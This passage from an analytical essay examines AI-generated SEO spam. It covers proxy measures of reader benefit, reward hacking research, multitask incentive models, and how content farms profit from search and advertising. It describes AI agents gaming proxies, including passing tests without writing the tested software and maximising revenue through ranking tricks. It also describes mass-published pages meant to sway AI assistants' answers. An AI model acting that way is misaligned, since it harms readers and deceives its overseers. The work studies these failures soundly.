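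The last case is a pancake recipe that is correct, clear and the same in substance as 400 others. It has no defect in any of the first three senses, and it works for the person who follows it. But any of the others would have worked as well, so adding this one to the web only wastes the work of making it. A version with metric quantities, or without eggs, might be a useful addition.

Slightly worse pages can do more damage in bulk than one at a time. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, model readers who have time for only a fraction σ of the m items on offer. A good item gives a reader benefit b_H and a poor one gives b_L, which is smaller but still positive. Readers can pick at random, or pay a cost c_A to seek out the good items. The most that careful picking can gain them is mσ(1−σ) extra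 good items, so it never pays if

mσ(1−σ)(b_H − b_L) < c_A

With 20 items, time for half of them and a quality gap of 1 between good and poor items, careful picking gains a reader at most 5. If the effort of picking takes away 10, readers stop picking carefully, and publishers, who earn the same for every view, stop making good items. Every poor item in the model benefits its reader somewhat, but readers can end up with only poor items to choose from. The model isn't based on data, and where the quality gap is small, so is the loss on each item. But it is a reason not to judge a network of 5,000 pages by a single page.

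### Three accounts of what is good for a reader

All of this assumes that we know what benefits a reader. The simplest account is that something is good for people if they choose it. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. Choices are easy to observe, and relying on them means nobody has to judge whether romance novels, for example, are worth reading. But this account counts the false medical page as a benefit, because parents chose to read and follow it.

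On a second account, what is good for people is what they would choose if they were well informed. This handles the page with the wrong dose, since no parent would follow it knowing about the error. It works less well for someone who watches cat videos until three in the morning. They already knew what the videos were like, but the next day they wish they had gone to bed. On a third account, what is good for people is what they endorse after thinking about what matters to them.

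In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the third account. They object to revealed preference mainly because it mixes people's values with impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the reason is ambition or fear of what the family would say. Institutions then pass the mistake along, as when a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

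Economists have tried to fix the idea by ignoring choices people make while addicted, or by "laundering" preferences to remove biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as a bias or as full information, and that the preferences can't determine this. These fixes also only remove bad evidence and don't show why people want what they want. The objections seem correct, though they matter more in some cases than others. We need an outside standard to say that a parent should know the right dose, but hardly anybody would dispute that standard.

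They propose "thick models of value" instead. A thick model is a structured record of what a person cares about, why they care about it, and how it connects to their other values. It also has rules about what can count as a value. One version defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", so getting rich for the sake of something else doesn't count. An assistant built this way might find that a user who asks about health wants to enjoy being active and has little interest in living as long as possible.

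The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people begin with a slogan or a biblical prohibition. When the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good answer, they may mention whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether somebody would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another, and an algorithm uses their judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

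The obvious worry is paternalism. If choices don't settle what is good for people, somebody else may end up deciding, and the people who design thick models probably don't share some common tastes, such as reading horoscopes. Edelman and colleagues answer that they restrict only the form of values, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without telling anybody what to say. They also want to use a person's own point of view to judge whether a change in that person's values is an improvement.

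The reply rebuts the charge that experts will impose their tastes, since a romance reader can reflect at length and still want another romance. It is weaker against the worry that the interviewer will influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. We can also conclude that a feed does its users no good, and decline to reward an agent for running it, without stopping anybody from watching.

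The choice between these accounts hardly matters for the kettle pages, because the reader wants a clean kettle, would want accurate instructions if fully informed, and on reflection would be glad to have found them quickly. The accounts lead to different conclusions about things like endless video feeds, which people use for hours and often regret.

### Products that users would pay to remove

Even a well-informed person who has thought it over may use something they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much they would have to pay each student to give up the app for four weeks while everybody else kept it. A computer drew the actual offer at random, so students had nothing to gain by overstating the figure. They then asked what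 the figure would be if all participating students at the same university had been offered money to quit. Finally, they asked whether each student would want a payment, or would give one up, to have all those students quit together.

| Average valuation by users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others have offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
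| Payment offered for everyone to quit, including oneself | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first question is the usual way to measure what a free app is worth, and on that measure both apps look valuable. The third question gives the opposite result. The difference between the two answers is the cost of being left out while others stay, which is $79 for TikTok ($55 plus $24) and $53 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, in which each person is better off using the product as long as others do, but would prefer that nobody did. When they repeated the experiment with map apps, where there is little to be left out of, users preferred keeping the app to having everyone quit together. This makes it less likely that the method produced the negative valuations of TikTok and Instagram.

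It is safer to conclude that many users are in such a trap than to say exactly how many. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and people who love an app may have been more likely to refuse. The mass deactivation never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Asked a plain hypothetical question, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without the app, far fewer than the 60% who had been willing to pay. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without the app, which was more than the share who had been willing to pay.

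The same mistaken comparison is possible with SEO spam, although it isn't a trap of this kind, because nobody feels left out for not having read a page about kettles. Suppose the kettle network takes so many visitors from the site it copied that the site closes. Searchers are now better off with the network's page than without it, and a survey might find that they would miss it. But they would have been better off if the network had never published anything, because they would still have the original site.

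## Payment as a stand-in for benefit

The agent behind the kettle pages earns the same advertising income whether or not the site it copied survives. An operator who judges the agent by that income is using revenue as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for benefit. The proxy works fairly well among ordinary sellers, because those who do more good tend to earn more. But it can fail badly once an agent searches for whatever raises revenue most, even if nothing else about the market has changed.

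### Ten units of effort

Suppose a seller has ten units of effort to divide between substance, such as testing instructions and checking facts, and ranking tricks, such as stuffing titles with keywords. Call the amounts s and r, so that s + r = 10. The results are:

revenue = s + 2r

benefit = 3s − r

A unit of substance earns 1 and does 3 units of good. A unit of tricks earns 2 because it brings in visitors, but it does 1 unit of net harm.

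Now suppose that most sellers, from habit or conscience, put 70% of their effort into substance and 30% into tricks. Each unit of effort then brings in 1.3 of revenue and creates 1.8 of benefit. A seller who puts in five units earns 6.5 and creates 9 of benefit, while one who puts in all ten earns 13 and creates 18. An economist who surveyed these sellers would find a perfect correlation between revenue and benefit, and might reasonably recommend revenue as a measure of benefit.

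An agent instructed to maximise revenue abandons the usual mix and moves every unit from substance to tricks, because each unit moved adds 1 to revenue, even though it also reduces benefit by 4.

| Split of ten units | Revenue | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All substance | 10 | 30 |
| 70% substance, 30% tricks | 13 | 18 |
| 25% substance, 75% tricks | 17.5 | 0 |
| All tricks | 20 | −10 |

The same formulas apply to the survey and the table. Revenue and benefit rise together when sellers differ in how hard they work, but move in opposite directions when sellers differ in how they split their effort. The second pattern couldn't appear in the survey because no seller in it had changed that split.

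Using payment as a stand-in for benefit is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In AI research the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a proxy while doing badly on the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an AI that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonus points instead of following the track, and universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective.

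Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that fits the effort example closely. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than the reference behaviour did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition as:

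J(best policy for the proxy) < J(reference policy)

Here J is the expected true reward, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. If the reference is the usual 70/30 mix with ten units of effort, the condition becomes −10 < 18, so the revenue maximiser has hacked its reward.

The damage an agent does depends on how far it shifts towards tricks. At 60/40 it earns 14 and still creates 14 of benefit. Profitable tricks may also run out. If only the first three units of tricks earned 2 each and any more earned 0.5, the most profitable mix would be 70/30, and a revenue maximiser would behave like everybody else. But an agent that is good at finding new tricks would remove this limit.

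### Paying for one task among several

Economists worked on the same problem with human employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught having given pupils the answers.)

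Their main example is a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, care or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work. They also assume that the builder finds effort on either task equally burdensome, and will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks. Under these assumptions, the best contract that combines a fixed wage with a bonus proportional to measured performance sets the bonus to zero. Any bonus, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on the usual explanation for fixed wages, that they protect workers from bad luck.

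In a more general version the two tasks compete less completely. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best commission on the measured task is:

commission = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more measured and unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and the ratio is a half, the best commission is −0.5, so the employer should penalise the measured task even though it is useful and easy to measure perfectly.

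If revenue is what gets measured, paying an AI agent a share of it draws effort away from anything about a page that doesn't affect its income. The alternative would be to give the agent a fixed computing budget and instructions to be useful. This depends on the agent doing decent work without a commission, as the builder does in the model. Language models already answer questions without a share of the revenue, so the assumption may be more realistic for them than for many builders. An agent on iLands has no such budget after its starting balance runs out.

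Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why strong sales incentives sometimes make sense. When they wrote, the owner of a fast-food franchise typically kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant in the same chain usually got no bonus. The franchisee owns the business and so loses money by neglecting it, whereas a large sales bonus would give the manager, who doesn't own it, a reason to neglect it. An agent that owns its website is more like the franchisee, but ownership only gives it a reason to protect the site's future income. For an SEO spam site, that income may depend little on whether the site benefits readers.

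The builder's bonus fails because nobody can measure part of the work. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies the more general case in which pay depends on something other than the employer's objective. Such contracts generally don't give workers the best possible incentives, even when the workers don't mind risk. How much is lost depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites an example from Baker's later work with two colleagues, in which a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair and the mechanics start telling customers they need repairs that aren't necessary.

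A variation on the effort example illustrates the size of the loss. Instead of having a fixed ten units, the agent can choose any amounts of s and r at a cost of (s² + r²)/2, and it receives a share k of revenue. It then chooses s = k and r = 2k, and benefit after the cost of effort is k − 2.5k². The best share is 20%, which yields a net benefit of 0.1, while letting the agent keep all of its revenue yields −1.5. If someone could pay for benefit directly, the agent would choose s = 3 and r = 0, for a net benefit of 4.5. Even the best commission on revenue achieves only about 2% of that, because the operator can weaken the incentive to use tricks only by also weakening the incentive to do anything useful.

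### What revenue leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when an AI keeps optimising an incomplete goal without limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute makes the person better off, and more of any attribute in the AI's goal raises its score on that goal. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall.

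One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention means that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 5, 5 and 7, in that order, and the system raises only advertising revenue by shrinking the other three in proportion:

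| Advertising revenue | Other three attributes together | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| 5.1 | 14.7 | 19.8 |
| 8.7 | 8.5 | 17.2 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The starting numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. Utility rises at first, because a little more revenue requires giving up little of anything else, and later falls well below where it began.

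The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute left out of the goal ends up at its minimum. The second, stronger theorem applies when any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad overall. Optimising any incomplete goal then eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition on extreme changes, some incomplete goals would be safe. Diminishing returns are one common reason the condition holds. As an attribute grows, the extra utility from spending more resources on it shrinks towards zero, while the omitted attributes become scarcer.

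If the goal is revenue, the omitted attributes include readers' time, the accuracy of pages and the survival of other sites. The theorem applies only if the agent can gain revenue by giving these up, and some do little harm even at their minimum. The table stops at 10 because no attribute in it can go below zero, but false medical advice can do far more damage. The theorem also doesn't predict when the decline will come, so a small business that starts to focus on revenue may well still be where the table shows utility rising.

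Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the AI from changing anything its proxy goal leaves out. In their model, this guarantees that gains in the proxy are real gains, but it requires knowing what has been left out. The other is for a person to keep revising the goal so that it includes whatever currently matters most. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. An agent that publishes 5,000 pages between monthly reviews doesn't meet the second condition.

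A goal can also go wrong by including something that is only a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward but then sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy reward for the intermediate state is even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent gets more reward on average by staying in the intermediate state forever. Having money is usually an intermediate state of this kind. An agent that is supposed to raise money and build a clinic, but also gets a small reward for each month it has money in the bank, might never build the clinic.

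### When a proxy cannot be hacked

If revenue is risky to optimise because it is incomplete, it would be useful to know which simple measures are safe. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Formally, there must be policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards under the proxy and the true objective. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

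They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone. Small simplifications can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones are.

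Their main theorem concerns agents that can vary their behaviour continuously, for example by changing how often they take each action. For such an agent, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is roughly because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If revenue and benefit weight the actions differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already earn close to the maximum.

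Revenue and benefit almost certainly don't rank every possible business strategy in the same order, so revenue is hackable for an agent free to choose any strategy. The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because it counts any disagreement between the two rankings, even over strategies that no agent would find. Skalse and colleagues write that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so an agent's good record in its first few weeks isn't strong evidence that revenue is a safe target.

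The result changes when the agent has only a finite list of policies. If at least two of them lead to different behaviour, some informative proxy is always unhackable, even though it doesn't match the true ranking exactly. Revenue isn't guaranteed to be such a proxy, but we can choose the list so that it is. In the effort example, an agent that may only decide how many units to work at the 70/30 mix can't raise revenue without raising benefit. A platform could apply this by letting agents sell only from a short menu of services that people had checked.

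### Contracts with gaps

A longer list of instructions probably wouldn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's reward to a contract and explain why neither is ever likely to be complete. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. But people can't think of every circumstance, writing them all down costs too much, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane.

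Incomplete contracts between people work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reference or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. "Turn $300 into as much as possible" is also an incomplete contract. A person given that instruction will probably assume it rules out wasting thousands of strangers' time, or will at least feel awkward about doing so. An AI agent may have learned similar norms in training, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it has.

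Economists' well-known solution to some incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent. The agent pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns, so it has a strong incentive to run the business well. This works if the agent doesn't mind risk and can afford the price. An AI agent that keeps what it earns and pays its own costs is in much the same position. But the sale aligns the agent with the firm's former owner, who wanted profit. Readers are not party to the contract before or after the sale.

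Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a broader version for AI. Their example is Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. They propose that the reward for such a system could take into account advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity as well as correct labels. This would probably have helped, since the mistake offended many people whose opinion mattered to Google. It would help less with harm that nobody notices, such as a reader losing 20 seconds.

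### Prices as a restraint on agents

Markets might discipline an agent even when its contract doesn't. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its firm's capacity A between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without writing the software that the test was meant to check. If b is the amount it diverts to the unauthorised task, the agent maximises:

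J = m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. X is total diversion by all agents, and m(X) is the share of profits that firms expect to keep. It is below 1 because diversion may cause a disaster that hits every firm. The score has diminishing returns:

f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score and b₀ sets how quickly the returns diminish. An agent that diverts anything does so up to the point where

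m(X) × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, where Πₐ is the profit from the last unit of useful capacity. The right side is the gain in the score. If the loss exceeds the gain even for the first unit, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent with a bad objective doesn't always act on it.

Falling wages help restrain diversion. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with and want fewer employees. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. With Pinter's illustrative production figures, diverting half of all capacity lowers output and wages by 13% and raises the profit from one more useful unit by 74%. That profit would rise by 59% if wages stayed the same, so most of the restraint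 comes from the scarcity of useful capacity and the rest from lower wages.

The risk of a common disaster works in the opposite direction. Its probability is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ is how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If it happens, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq. The disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore expects little profit from useful work and diverts more itself. In one illustration, where a disaster destroys 99% of income, this produces three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. Firms expect to keep about 86% of their profits in the first outcome and 2% in the last, although the agents have the same objectives in both.

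Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single outcome in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the chance of a disaster in a year is at most 1.3%. These values are AI models' guesses about AI models, and in some of their more pessimistic scenarios the chance of disaster is 68% or 83%.

In the model, more checking of agents can lower welfare. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ. An owner who buys it expects more useful work at the current wage. But when every owner buys it, firms produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents go back to some of their diversion. Each owner has therefore overestimated the return on verification. If there were no common risk, everyone would gain if all firms verified slightly less than they had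 chosen to. Because verification also makes a disaster less likely, the net effect of such a cut could be positive or negative once the common risk is included. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

Pinter's results bear only indirectly on SEO spam. In the model, profit is the owner's true goal, the test score is the proxy, and everything firms produce is worth having. An agent that spends all its capacity on profitable spam diverts none of it by this definition. In the effort example, prices that kept such an agent working for its owner's profit would keep it producing 20 in revenue and −10 in benefit. With spam, profit may itself be a proxy for benefit, and market discipline that makes agents pursue profit more closely can reduce the benefit they produce.

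### Competition, repeat custom and law

Defenders of revenue as a measure can reply that real markets punish tricks. Customers don't come back, rivals offer something better, and courts fine fraudsters. This is a good reply for much of the economy, and the effort example can include it. Suppose each unit of substance also brings in v of future orders, and each unit of tricks carries an expected penalty of f from fines and refunds. Then:

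revenue after penalties = (1 + v)s + (2 − f)r

A revenue maximiser now puts everything into substance if v + f is greater than 1. With v at 0.6 and f at 0.5, it earns 16 and creates a benefit of 30. Revenue still isn't equal to benefit, but maximising revenue leads to the right choice.

If v is 0.4 instead, the agent puts everything into tricks, earns 15 and causes 10 of harm. Slightly weaker repeat custom has reduced benefit by 40. Safeguards that are slightly too weak may still work on people who are partly inclined to be honest, but in this example they have no effect on an agent that takes whichever option pays more. The penalty also has to allow for tricks that go unnoticed. If the authorities catch one in twenty, an expected penalty of 0.5 requires a fine of 10, or five times what the trick earned.

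Competition favours whatever earns the most, so it improves what people get only when customers can recognise substance and pay for it. Suppose ten units of effort cost every seller 12. A seller who puts all of that effort into substance loses 2, the ordinary seller makes 1, and one who puts it all into tricks makes 8. If competition for staff or computing raises the cost to 14, the ordinary seller goes out of business too, leaving only the seller who uses tricks.

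Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set out the first welfare theorem of economics, which gives conditions under which voluntary trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. All information must be common knowledge, nobody can have market power, trading must cost nothing, and people must be able to trade everything that matters, including effects on third parties. No real market meets these conditions, but some come much closer than others.

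Revenue is likely to stay close to benefit when the person who uses a product also pays for it, can soon tell whether it is any good, and can find the seller again. Outsiders must also lose little or be able to claim compensation. A restaurant with regular customers meets most of these conditions. So does an agent that sells a weekly research report to the same client, as long as the client can check it. An agent that can drop a name that has a bad reputation and start again under a new one for the price of a domain meets fewer. The kettle pages fail most of them, so v and f are both close to zero unless the search engine or the advertising network makes them larger.

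## How automated content earns money from search and advertising

Search engines and advertising networks both have reasons to penalise the kettle pages, because bad results drive away searchers and adverts that sell nothing drive away advertisers. But neither can observe how much a page helps its readers, so they rely on signals that software can collect, such as links from other sites and the number of adverts that appeared on a screen. Like revenue, these signals are proxies for benefit, and a bulk publisher can produce them without helping readers.

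### From a query to a payout

A bulk publisher starts with a list of queries. SEO tools estimate how often people search for a phrase and how much advertisers bid to appear next to it. A high figure suggests that people want an answer, but it doesn't show whether they already get one. Thousands of people may look up kettle limescale every month, and nearly all of them may find good instructions. When a page cost $50 to write, a publisher had some reason to look for questions that nobody had answered well. At a few cents a page, it can cover every query on the list. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026), an advertising industry body that fights fraud, classified 11,552 sites as AI slop. Like the older content farms, which publish cheap pages in bulk for advertising or referral income, these sites covered parenting, travel, recipes, hairstyles, personal finance and how-to topics.

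Software then writes the pages. A long, fluent article used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent time on the subject. DoubleVerify's *Inside an AI Slop Factory* describes AutoBait, a network whose operators generated slideshows at 4 cents a slide. (DoubleVerify sells advertisers a service that checks where their adverts appear.) An AutoBait article had up to 56 slides, so it cost at most $2.24 to generate. Other bulk sites consist mostly of templates filled from a database. GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), an SEO consultant's account of four sites that lost their rankings, describes one that software had assembled from Amazon's product data. The site had referral links back to Amazon and what looked like AI-written text at the bottom of its pages, and some product categories had no pictures.

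The search engine ranks the candidate pages partly by relevance, which it checks by comparing the query with the words and meaning of each page. Spam can easily pass this check because a language model can write a page around any query. Links are harder to produce. Google's original ranking method treated them as recommendations, since a site owner who links to a page probably thinks it is worth visiting. A new spam site has few links, but an operator can take over an old address that has plenty. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), AutoBait exploited the history and traffic of existing domains. One of its sites was connected to a financial blogger who had died. Links to a site like that still work, although the people who made them were recommending someone else's writing.

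A network can also exploit a known publisher's reputation by imitating its web address. An earlier network, which DoubleVerify named Synthetic Echo, used addresses such as espn24.co.uk, which readers and advertisers could mistake for ESPN's.

A click suggests that a result looked promising, and a searcher who comes straight back to try another result was probably disappointed. Bulk publishers can get the click with a title that overstates what the page contains. They can also delay the searcher's return, for example by putting the answer near the end of a slideshow. Software can't easily tell a reader who is still looking for the answer from one who is enjoying the page.

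Some operators buy visitors instead of relying on search engines to send them. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes adverts in which AI-generated women offer virtual companionship. People who click arrive at paid search results and AI-written pages full of adverts for real brands. The industry calls such sites "made for advertising" (MFA) because they exist mainly to show adverts. The operator profits when a visitor brings in more advertising revenue than they cost to attract. DoubleVerify counted over 2 million visits a month to networks of these sites in early 2026 and estimated that one network could take in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

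As a page loads, it sends out a request for an advert to fill each space. Advertisers' software bids for the space in a fraction of a second, and the winner's advert appears. The industry calls this programmatic advertising. The bidding software has no time to judge an article, so advertisers screen pages by scores such as how often adverts there were visible and how much of the traffic came from bots. Good scores indicate that a real person had the advert in front of them. TAG compared AI slop with ordinary pages on these measures:

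| | AI slop | Ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts that were visible | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Invalid traffic, such as bots | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Price of a thousand adverts that pass the checks | $7.08 | $6.15 |
| Sites built from a template | 30.0% | 1.2% |

Slop did better on both scores, and advertisers paid 15% more for it. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* explains that bulk sites' income depends on passing the checks, so they load fast, have advertising spaces that software can measure, and avoid bots. They can do this without faking anything, because a person is looking at the advert and the standard checks don't assess the article beside it.

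Finally, the advertising network counts impressions (adverts displayed) and pays the publisher a share of the proceeds. An impression is a proxy for a chance to persuade someone, but a publisher can increase impressions without attracting more people. AutoBait's slides could hold eight banners each, and the banners changed every few seconds. A reader who went through all 56 slides would load at least 448 adverts. If the operator received only $1 per thousand, that reader would bring in 45 cents, and five such readers would pay for the page.

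A shop pays a referral fee only when somebody buys after following a page's link, but it pays whether or not the page persuaded them. This makes the fee a weaker signal of value than it may seem. Someone who already wants a particular kettle might find a page of referral links before they find Amazon's own listing, click through and buy. Amazon then pays a commission on a sale it would have made anyway.

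### Pages aimed at AI assistants

Many people now read an AI-written answer and never look at the list of links. Google shows summaries called AI Overviews with its search results and offers a conversational search called AI Mode. Such assistants typically search the web, read some of the pages and combine them into an answer. A claim that appears on several pages looks more reliable than a claim on one, which makes sense if different people wrote the pages independently. But one operator can publish 50 pages that all recommend the same kettle, and an assistant may treat them as 50 opinions.

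Marketers call the work of getting into these answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that brands and publishers now compete to influence what chatbots recommend. The money probably comes more often from product sales than from adverts, because a page's adverts earn nothing if the assistant's user never opens the page. This may be worse for readers than ordinary spam, because an assistant can confidently repeat a recommendation from a page that readers would see was thin if they opened it.

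Google has begun to treat the manipulation of AI answers as spam. *Google Search Update*, a guide on an SEO company's blog, dates Google's policy against it to 15 May 2026. *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope* (Southern, 2026) reports that a spam update the following month covered it. GSQi adds that a site that falls in Google's ordinary results can also fall in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and in ChatGPT when it searches through Google. Assistants therefore get some protection from Google's spam filter, but its mistakes affect them too.

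### Why cheaper pages produce a flood

Cheap writing might seem to save publishers money. A simple model suggests that it mostly makes them publish more. Suppose ten publishers compete for searches that bring in $5,000 of advertising income a month. Their pages are equally good, and each publisher's share of the income equals its share of the pages. This is a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. If one publisher spends x dollars on pages and the other nine spend Y between them, then:

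profit = 5,000 × x / (x + Y) − x

The publisher gains by spending more until an extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when

5,000 × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If all ten spend the same, Y is 9x and the solution is x = $450. The price of a page doesn't appear in the equation, so it affects only how many pages the $450 buys.

| | At $50 a page | At 5 cents a page |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per publisher | 9 | 9,000 |
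| Pages in total | 90 | 90,000 |
| Each publisher's share of visits | 10% | 10% |
| Each publisher's spending | $450 | $450 |
| Each publisher's profit | $50 | $50 |

Each publisher's share of the visits stays the same, and together they still spend $4,500 to divide $5,000. But the search engine now has a thousand times as many pages to sort, and readers lose time whenever it sorts them badly.

Publishers adopt the cheap method because the first to use it makes a large profit, even though they end up no richer once all of them use it. Suppose one publisher can make pages for 5 cents each while the others still pay $50. It publishes 100 pages for $5. A rival who publishes one page gets at most 1/101 of the $5,000 income, or $49.50, and loses 50 cents. The rivals do better to leave, and the first publisher keeps almost the whole $5,000. Once everyone has the method, each publisher's profit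 returns to $50.

The model is harsh because it leaves out search engines' efforts to discount pages that add nothing. Suppose a publisher's share depended on the square root of its page count, so that four times as many pages counted for only twice as much. Each publisher would then spend $225 and publish 4,500 of the cheap pages. That halves the waste, but it also raises each publisher's profit to $275, which would attract more publishers. A search engine does more good by rewarding something readers want. If visits depended on tested instructions, for example, each publisher would spend its $450 on better instructions.

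The prize is also fixed in this contest, although pages that answer new questions can bring in new visits.

### How good producers get driven out

The contest assumed equally good pages. The economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains what can happen when quality varies and buyers can't see it. Sellers know whether their cars are sound but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

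Advertisers can be in the same position as car buyers. Suppose a thousand impressions on a good page are worth $8 to an advertiser and cost the publisher $5 to supply, while a thousand on a bad page are worth $1 and cost 10 cents. If 80% of impressions are on good pages, an advertiser who can't tell them apart will pay up to $6.60, and good publishers stay in business. At 50%, the advertiser will pay only $4.50, so good publishers lose money and close. The price then falls to $1, and bad publishers still make 90 cents per thousand impressions.

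AI can push a market towards this point by making bad pages much cheaper to produce. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop network costing advertisers millions* argues that a journalist paid near professional rates can't compete on price per impression with a system that produces an article for under $2.25.

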